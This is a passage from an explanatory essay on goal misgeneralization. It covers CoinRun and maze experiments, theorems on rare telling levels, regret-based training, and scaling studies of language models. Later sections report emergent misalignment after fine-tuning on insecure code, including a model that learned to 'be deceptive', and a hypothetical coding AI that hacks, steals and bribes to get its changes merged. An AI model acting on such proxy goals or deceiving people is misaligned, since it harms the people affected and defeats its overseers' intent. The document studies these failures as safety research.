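More varied training levels help only if the variation separates the proxy goal from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in only 2 percent of training levels made the agents much less likely to run past it in the test, and doing so more often helped further.

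This is surprising because, at that rate, an agent that ignores the coin and always runs to the end loses only 1 percent of the reward if it touches half of the moved coins on its way.

The maze agents needed more variation in training than the CoinRun agents did. When the same team enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear, from one square to 16 by 16, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. The team found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese. It may be because the region always lay around the top right, so heading there and then looking for the cheese still worked, whereas in the 2 percent of CoinRun levels that broke the usual pattern, the coin could be anywhere in the level.

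But spreading the exceptions more widely isn't always enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the size of the region containing the exceptional cheese positions in their own maze game, and standard training did badly at every size. The exceptions were probably too rare for their location to matter.

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues got the useful variety from longer episodes, which gave the agents practice in a world without monsters.

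### Does the goal change gradually or switch?

Most of these results are averages, so they don't show whether each agent's goal moves gradually towards the intended one or whether some agents switch goals and others don't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked at individual agents by running one from each training condition in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting square but different cheese positions. Agents trained on a larger share of levels with the cheese away from the corner reached it in more of the mazes. Some agents also had blind spots, cheese positions where they failed although they succeeded elsewhere.

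This suggests that behavioural distance shrinks gradually, a few positions at a time. Conceptual distance changes more abruptly. Once an agent goes for cheese anywhere outside the corner, a good description of its goal has to mention cheese, and the remaining error is a condition about where the cheese is. A modest change in training can therefore move a goal from "far" to "near" while the agent still fails in most mazes. (Each of these maps shows a different agent, from a single training run, so they don't show one agent's goal changing over time.)

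### Two theorems about rare conflicts

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove when conflicts between the goals can be too rare in training to prevent goal misgeneralization. They divide levels into two kinds. In an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. In a telling level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than some amount $C$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of telling levels in training and $\beta$ their share after training, where all other levels are ordinary.

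Let $V(\pi)$ be the average intended reward of a policy $\pi$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Standard training tries to maximize this average over the training levels, but it never does so perfectly, so suppose it ends with some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The first theorem states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy goal as well as possible after training and satisfies both

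$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ge \max_{\pi'}V_{\text{train}}(\pi')-\varepsilon$$

and

$$V_{\text{later}}(\pi)<\max_{\pi'}V_{\text{later}}(\pi')-\beta C$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each telling level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. After training, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels. For example, if 1 percent of training levels are telling, training gets within 2 percent of the best score, and every later level is telling with $C=0.9$, then a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.9 afterwards.

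The theorem shows that training might end with such a policy, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a loss of roughly 1 percent was enough to correct most of the CoinRun agents' behaviour.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective. The regret of a policy in a level $\theta$ is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

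This is the numerator of outcome loss. Suppose that an adversary picks whatever mixture of levels $\Lambda$ gives the policy the most regret, and that training looks for the policy whose worst case is mildest. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result,

$$\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon$$

then the policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score afterwards, for every later mixture of the same levels:

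$$V_{\text{later}}(\pi)\ge\max_{\pi'}V_{\text{later}}(\pi')-\varepsilon$$

An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the later one. The rarity of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy no longer matters, because the adversary can choose only those levels for as long as the agent does badly in them.

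The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals the agent might learn, and if the reward is correct in those levels. It applies only to levels the adversary can choose, so it doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to simulate. The bound is looser if the agent can't see everything relevant about a level.

Choosing mazes by regret rather than by low reward also matters. An adversary that minimizes the agent's reward can pick mazes where the cheese is walled off, and no agent can learn anything from those. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, for most training mixtures about 80 percent of the mazes in the adversary's collection were unsolvable, compared with 18 percent of ordinary levels. The agents didn't learn to play even ordinary levels well.

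### How rare is too rare?

The team tested both objectives in three games, varying the share of telling levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In Keys and Chests and the maze with cheese in the corner, standard training went wrong until about a tenth of the levels were telling. In the third game, the cheese was on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in telling ones, and the agents tended to go for the dish. Standard training needed only about 1 percent telling levels to prevent this.

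In both the corner and dish games, a mouse that goes to the wrong place gets almost no reward in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. When these levels are equally common in both games, the mouse loses about the same share of its training reward. Yet they had to be about ten times as common in the corner game as in the dish game to correct the agents. How common they need to be therefore depends on the task and the proxy.

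To approximate the second objective, the researchers stored 4,096 levels where the agent's regret seemed highest and trained the agent on them repeatedly. A more flexible version also edited these levels to make similar ones. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1 percent of the levels were telling, a tenth of what standard training needed. The most advanced version, which edited levels and calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games at every share above zero, even one in 100,000. The weaker versions failed below some threshold, despite the theorem, because they rarely or never found a telling level to store.

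When no levels distinguished the intended goal from an unintended one, the methods succeeded only if the edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The method also increased training time in the two cheese games from about 40 minutes to about 80.

Longer training helped a little. When one in a thousand levels of the dish game distinguished the intended goal from going for the dish, agents under standard training gradually stopped going for the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, because more training should reduce $\varepsilon$. When such levels were even rarer, standard training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

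### The features a network picks up

Prominence also mattered in the dish game. The agent saw the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of thing. One grid marked the cheese, but six identical grids marked the dish, because the researchers wanted a clear case of the failure. The extra grids made the failure much more likely. With only one grid for the dish, even standard training was fairly resistant to it, including when levels that distinguished the two goals were rare.

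This is good evidence that the proxy's prominence affected how far the agent strayed, since only the prominence changed while the levels and the reward stayed the same. The regret-based methods performed about equally well with any number of grids.

Brown and Young also studied prominence, but built it in less directly. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second object, either red or black, with one of the four shapes. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

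They tested every agent on pairs of objects. Adding a new colour and two new shapes made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs, and each agent had 100 episodes with each pair. These 108 agents had never needed to choose between two objects in training, so their choices could have been erratic.

The choices turned out to be fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, much as chess ratings do for players, and predicted that the agent would pick object A over object B with probability

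$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. For each agent, 24 numbers therefore summarize its behaviour across 276 environments quite well. The 89.7 percent figure covers a larger set of about 300 agents, including some that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

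The scores show that shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. Of all the features in the training goals, crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour over shape when it preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although part of that preference came from how the game drew its images. Networks therefore don't always favour shape over colour. Which feature a network learns depends on its architecture and on how the images present each feature, and a person looking at the same maze may not notice the feature the network uses.

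### Earlier goals persist

An agent's first goal still influenced its choices after it trained on a second. Agents that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have these strong preferences. This pattern held on average across all the agents trained on two goals in sequence.

When an agent was trained on two goals in sequence and the goals shared a feature, the first could also prevent it from learning the second properly. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross became more attracted to red, but far less attracted to crosses than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. Reversing the order could substantially change the agent's preferences if the goals shared a feature, but made little difference otherwise.

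A likely explanation is that an agent that already goes for red things will reach a red cross and earn the reward without using the cross's shape, so training has little left to correct. Animals show a similar effect, called blocking. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that is later presented with the tone.

Agents trained on a greater variety of colours and shapes also pursued more kinds of objects in general, so variety can broaden what an agent pursues as well as correct it. Training with moved coins helped the CoinRun agent learn what was irrelevant, while training with a new goal object in these mazes mostly added to the objects the agent pursued.

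### Predicting the learned goal

Brown and Young used these patterns to predict what an agent would pursue from its training history alone. Their method simulates training on a tiny model of the agent's preferences instead of on its 4.8-million-parameter network.

The model describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, with a one for its colour and a one for its shape. The agent is represented by ten adjustable numbers $w$, and the value it places on an object is

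$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents. It sets how quickly an agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. If the maze contains objects $a$ and $b$, the chance of reaching $a$ first is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

During simulated training, the model repeatedly adjusts $w$ to increase

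$$J=p+\tau h(p)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of reaching the training object, and $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is a measure of randomness that is greatest when $p$ is one half. The number $\tau$ keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect, as real agents aren't. The slope of $J$ is

$$\nabla J=(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi$$

so $w$ always moves in the direction $S^T\phi$ and stops when $v=1/\tau$. If $w_0$ and $v_0$ are the values before a stage of training, then afterwards

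$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-v_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

The second stage starts with the values the agent had at the end of the first. This formula accounts for both effects of training history. Earlier values persist unless the new goal pushes against them. If the agent already values the new object, $1/\tau-v_0$ is small, so its values change little.

Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 numbers (55 in $S$, plus $\tau$ and a common starting value) to the choices of 298 real agents. With these fitted numbers, the formula gives the following values for three features.

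| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Both agents value a red cross at about 1.43, the sum of the values they assign to its color and shape, so they would do equally well on the final training task they shared. But they would usually choose differently between a blue cross and a red diamond. In episodes where the agent reaches either object, the first agent should choose the cross about 82 percent of the time, and the second should choose the diamond about 93 percent of the time.

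The model also lets one estimate behavioural distance before a test. The agent trained only on red crosses should choose a blue cross over a red cross about 30 percent of the time, but a red diamond over a red cross only about 9 percent of the time. How far an agent strays therefore depends on which alternatives are present as well as on what it learned.

The full model scored about 89 percent, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 percent is the best possible fit with separate, additive values for colour and shape. A version given only the last training goal scored about 67 percent, so training history clearly matters. A version given both goals but not their order scored 88 percent, so order matters much less overall than the example above might suggest. After being fitted to agents with one stage of training, the model also predicted those with two stages, with about half the error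 of random guessing.

So we can predict how far an agent will stray, at least in these mazes. But the researchers knew in advance which features mattered, and they had hundreds of similar agents from which to learn the network's tendencies. The model can't predict a goal based on a feature missing from its list, such as "top right corner". All the agents used one architecture and one training algorithm. The researchers also ran each training history only once, which hides the effect of luck. That effect can be large, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that identical training led agents to prefer different objects.

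### Are proxies simpler or more rewarding?

The experiments provide good evidence for three causes: the rarity of training situations that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, the prominence of the proxy, and the agent's earlier training. When researchers changed each one, the agents' behaviour changed too. Rarity is the best tested and affected agents in several games, while the evidence on earlier training comes from a single kind of maze.

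Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or "denser", meaning that opportunities to achieve it come up more often. Both ideas are plausible, but the team doesn't test either.

Keys and Chests, cited as an example of a denser proxy, is a less clear case than it looks. Keys were scarcer than chests in training, so a skilled agent opened about as many chests as it collected keys. Keys are easier to get than opened chests only for an unskilled agent, which can stumble on a key but can't open a chest without one. Density might therefore explain why an agent learns to value keys early in training, but it doesn't so easily explain why the agent still overvalues them at the end. The early goal could persist through training, though nobody has checked this. A proper test would change how often the agent comes across the proxy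 while keeping the proxy's relation to reward the same.

Simplicity is also a problematic explanation, because it's easy to call a goal simpler after seeing an agent learn it. "Go right" seems simpler than "find the coin". But red is arguably simpler to detect than a cross, since a single pixel is enough, and the agent trained on a red cross still preferred crosses. In the dish game, a marked square is equally simple whether it stands for cheese or a dish, and the extra grids made the dish more prominent without making it simpler. Until someone measures simplicity before training and uses it to predict which goal an agent will learn, the claim that agents tend to learn simpler proxies remains a conjecture.

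## How much can these cases tell us about more capable systems?

Most documented cases involve small networks in toy worlds that researchers built to show that goal misgeneralization can happen. They are weak evidence about how far a more capable system's goal would stray, because the researchers chose which failures to look for, which proxies the agents could learn, and which results to publish. Newer studies compare language models of different sizes. In some, larger models strayed further from the intended goal, and in others they strayed less.

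### How the cases came to be chosen

Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah describes from memory how much coaxing each one took, and warns that some details are probably wrong.

Monster Gridworld took the most work. From the start, the team wanted an agent that needs shields in short episodes and keeps collecting them in long ones. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. In another version the agent wandered almost at random, possibly because the apples and shields were so densely packed that planning a route helped little. Tree Gridworld began as the same shield game for an agent that never stops learning, but the team couldn't find an algorithm that learned it.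 They removed the shields, and the simpler game worked after a little tuning. The Gopher example worked immediately, and MEDAL-ADR and InstructGPT needed no adjustment.

Coaxing doesn't necessarily exaggerate how far a goal strayed. Some of it only made the agents competent, which any demonstration needs. But making the monsters faster made shields more necessary in training, which strengthened the proxy.

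The team's rules for accepting an example probably had more effect on the distances. The system had to behave badly in the new setting, keep visible skills there, and have a nameable goal, meaning a non-trivial task at which it did nearly as well as possible. The published cases therefore leave out learned goals so close to the intended one that the system still behaves well, and goals too strange or muddled to put into words. The model that made up facts in its summaries failed the last requirement because nobody could name its goal. The cut-off for bad behaviour was also informal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define what counts as low reward.

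Research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, suggests how much selection can matter. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study reported a misalignment rate of 20 percent on eight questions its researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Shah and colleagues would like a similar correction for goal misgeneralization. One could list the features of the world that stayed fixed in training, vary them in the test, and count what fraction cause the failure.

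A few cases that nobody designed come from medical imaging. Shah and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and a pneumonia classifier that was more likely to find the disease in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. A ruler is a very different thing from a tumour, so a system can learn a distant proxy even when no experimenter has planted one. But an image classifier barely has a goal, and both classifiers may have used signs of disease as well as the unwanted feature.

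### Closeness that the experiments guaranteed

When the designers of a toy case choose what correlates with the reward, they also determine how far the learned goal can stray. If the coin in CoinRun had always been next to a particular monster rather than at the end of the level, the agents might have learned to approach that monster. When Shah and colleagues scattered the training coins over the last fifth of the level, their agents pursued coins anywhere in the level. The same team could therefore produce a fairly distant goal or the intended one by changing one setting. An average over the published cases would reflect such settings at least as much as any general tendency of training.

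The researchers also named most of the goals after seeing the behaviour, and naturally chose short phrases about things they had put in the game. Brown and Young largely avoided this by measuring each agent's preferences among 24 coloured shapes. For an agent trained to reach a red cross, 15 of the 24 objects are neither red nor a cross, so an agent with random preferences would favour one of those 15 objects 62.5 percent of the time. In training mazes with only one object, an agent that went to anything that wasn't wall or floor would also have earned full reward. Yet agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with the training goal. This modestly supports the near-miss expectation, because training did not force that resemblance.

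In any such experiment, however, the learned goal is bound to be somewhat close to the intended one. An agent that scores well in training must act there much like an agent with the intended goal, so whatever it pursues must be linked to the reward somehow. Both expectations predict this closeness, so observing it doesn't favour either.

The guarantee is weaker for a system that understands it is being trained. Katja Grace concedes that a system that only pretends to have the intended goal could have almost any other. CoinRun agents could not pretend in this way because they know nothing about training, but language models know a good deal about it. Ngo and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. Such knowledge is one ingredient of deception, though having it is far from using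 it to deceive anyone.

Small environments also limit how far a learned goal can stray from the intended one. A CoinRun agent encounters platforms, monsters, a coin and a wall, and it can run and jump. The most remote goal it could competently pursue is reaching some other place or object in the same level. It would have learned something like "go right" even if the gross-divergence expectation were entirely correct about capable systems, so its behavior is no evidence against that expectation.

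### What ten close cases are worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such cases can settle. Suppose near-miss theorists expect 90 percent of toy cases to look conceptually close. Gross-divergence theorists, who know that toy worlds guarantee some closeness, expect 80 percent. Each close case then multiplies the odds in favour of the near-miss expectation by

$$\frac{0.9}{0.8}=1.125$$

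and ten independent ones multiply them by $1.125^{10}\approx 3.2$. Someone who started out undecided would end up about 76 percent confident in the near-miss expectation.

A distant case multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.2, or one half, which cancels about six close cases. How one classifies CoinRun or MEDAL-ADR therefore affects the odds more than another gridworld case in which an agent collects more of an item than intended.

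The cases aren't independent, either. Two teams produced most of them. Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from a single collection and used the same method in each, linking a proxy to the reward in training and breaking the link in the test. Tree Gridworld was developed from Monster Gridworld. All the cases also rely on the same judgement about what counts as "close".

To see how much this matters, suppose that under either view there is an even chance that the shared recipe makes every case look close, whatever training tends to do elsewhere. To keep the overall expectations at 90 and 80 percent, the chance of a close case when the recipe doesn't force it must be 80 percent for near-miss theorists and 60 percent for gross-divergence theorists. Ten close cases out of ten then multiply the odds by

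$$\frac{0.5+0.5\times 0.8^{10}}{0.5+0.5\times 0.6^{10}}\approx\frac{0.554}{0.503}\approx 1.10$$

If the way the cases were built could have forced the learned goals to stay close to the intended ones, ten cases that all show close goals provide slightly less evidence about more capable systems than one does, because such a uniform result is mostly a sign that the method forced it. This example is extreme, since the documented cases also include distant goals, such as the maze agent's goal of reaching the corner. Still, similar cases add far less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

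### Are these failures of capability?

One commenter on *more examples of goal misgeneralization* argues that the examples are failures of capability and are not evidence about rebellious AI. In Monster Gridworld, for instance, the world changes and the agent cannot learn about the change, so its failure is unsurprising. If this is right, the problem should shrink as systems improve.

Shah did not answer that comment directly, but he replied to a similar one. Another reader had concluded that systems can misgeneralize while staying surprisingly competent in weird circumstances, but that this isn't the default in most situations. Shah agreed about the systems of the time, which were not very general or competent, but disagreed about future systems, which he expected to be more general and competent. He added that language models in weird circumstances still look competent in some ways, but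 that his team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them.

This reply is a prediction, not evidence. The better answer is the team's requirement that a little tuning would be enough to teach the intended task. The agents trained on 100-step episodes learned to stop collecting useless shields, so that kind of network could learn the intended behaviour. This doesn't show that a *little* tuning would have been enough for the 25-step agent, so the objection still has some force there. It is weaker against MEDAL-ADR, which would have lost fewer points if it had been worse at navigating.

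### Better concepts and more options

More capability could bring a learned goal closer to the intended one. According to the near-miss argument, a network that already has a good concept of the intended goal learns that goal easily. If so, a large language model's proxies may be less crude than those in the toy cases.

But a more capable system also has more ways to pursue whatever goal it has. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system meant to write useful changes to software that has instead learned to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts them. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write good code. Later, the system becomes able to break into other computers, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. They consider the story quite implausible as written, but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

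More options don't always make a slightly wrong goal more costly, however. Suppose an agent picks from $n$ options, each of which has an intended value and a learned value. Both values follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The agent takes the option with the highest learned value. If the best of $n$ options is worth $m_n$ on average, the agent gets $0.9\,m_n$, and its outcome loss compared with a random choice is

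$$L=\frac{m_n-0.9\,m_n}{m_n-0}=0.1$$

With 10 options, $m_n$ is about 1.54, and with 1,000 it is about 3.24. The agent with 1,000 options gives up about twice as much in absolute terms, but it also gains about twice as much, so the outcome loss stays at 0.1.

Suppose that one option in a thousand is like junk food, with an enormous learned value and an average intended value of 0. At least one such option turns up about 1 percent of the time among 10 options, and 63 percent of the time among 1,000. The agent takes it whenever it can, so its loss rises from about 0.11 to about 0.67, although its goal is the same. The danger comes from rare options whose learned value is far above their intended value, and a test with few options would seldom include one. The two camps disagree partly about how common such options will be for a very capable system, and we can't learn that from gridworlds.

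### What happens as models grow

The most direct test would be to train models of several sizes with a correct reward and the same available proxy, then measure how far each one strays from the intended goal. Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with labelled questions comes closest. The same failure appeared in models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, but the researchers had introduced the fault deliberately. Other recent studies measure related things, such as whether a model follows a general rule or a superficial pattern.

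Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and then asked for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. Both rules fit the examples, much as two goals can fit the same training. Across tests of this kind, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 strongly tended to continue the pattern, while the 32-billion-parameter version did the real task more often.

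The larger model was still unreliable. On the sums test it scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data can determine which one the model uses. They found the same swings in larger models on harder tasks. So size seems to help a model learn the intended rule, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it at a given point in training.

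*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found a similar result in reasoning training. Given the same data and training procedure, more capable models were more likely to learn reasoning patterns that transferred to other tasks, while weaker ones tended to imitate surface features, such as long answers.

But *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports the reverse for new facts. The researchers taught models facts about some members of a taxonomy and tested whether the models extended them to related members. With a fixed amount of data, models with 70 million and one billion parameters did so best. Larger models memorized the facts faster but generalized more slowly, probably because a model that can memorize every example can fit the data without learning the underlying rule. The study tested facts rather than goals, but a large model could also fit its reward case by case without learning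 a general rule.

The strongest evidence that larger models stray further comes from fine-tuning on bad examples. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, then had them complete neutral sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed them. One model wrote that it would end the friendship when trained on secure code, but that it would confront the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. Another AI model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 10, and the gap between the two versions' scores measures how far the misbehaviour spread.

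| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 200 (estimated) | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.0 |

The correlation between size and gap was 0.67 across the 13 models. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. Only two of the 12 open models had a significant gap in both training runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters.

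Size does not fully explain the differences between models, though. The average gap differs by a factor of two between the two 671-billion-parameter models, and it is larger for the 70-billion-parameter model than for one more than three times its size. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, although that result was not statistically significant. These experiments used deliberately faulty feedback, so they measure how widely a fault spreads rather than how often correct feedback produces a wrong goal.

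They do suggest that rich concepts can work against the designers. In some runs, the model seemed to learn something general, like "be deceptive", that included writing insecure code as a special case. A small model that lacks such a concept can learn only to write the code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer them afterwards. This is consistent with the near-miss argument that the concepts a model brings to its training influence how it generalizes, but those concepts can spread misbehaviour as well as good behaviour.

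A more capable system might also fail without pursuing any consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is measured as the share of the error that comes from variance. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. In all the models tested, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer.

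A model's incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes less erratic overall. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, variance makes up 25 percent of its error. If a larger model has 0.02 and 0.03, the share is 60 percent, even though both parts have fallen. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. The team interprets this as a sign that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

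That gives some support to the near-miss expectation, but the networks in the imitation task saw only correct examples, with no deliberately planted proxy. A CoinRun agent tested only on ordinary levels would also appear to have learned the right objective. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their questions had known right answers, and they acknowledge that extracting hidden goals remains an open problem.
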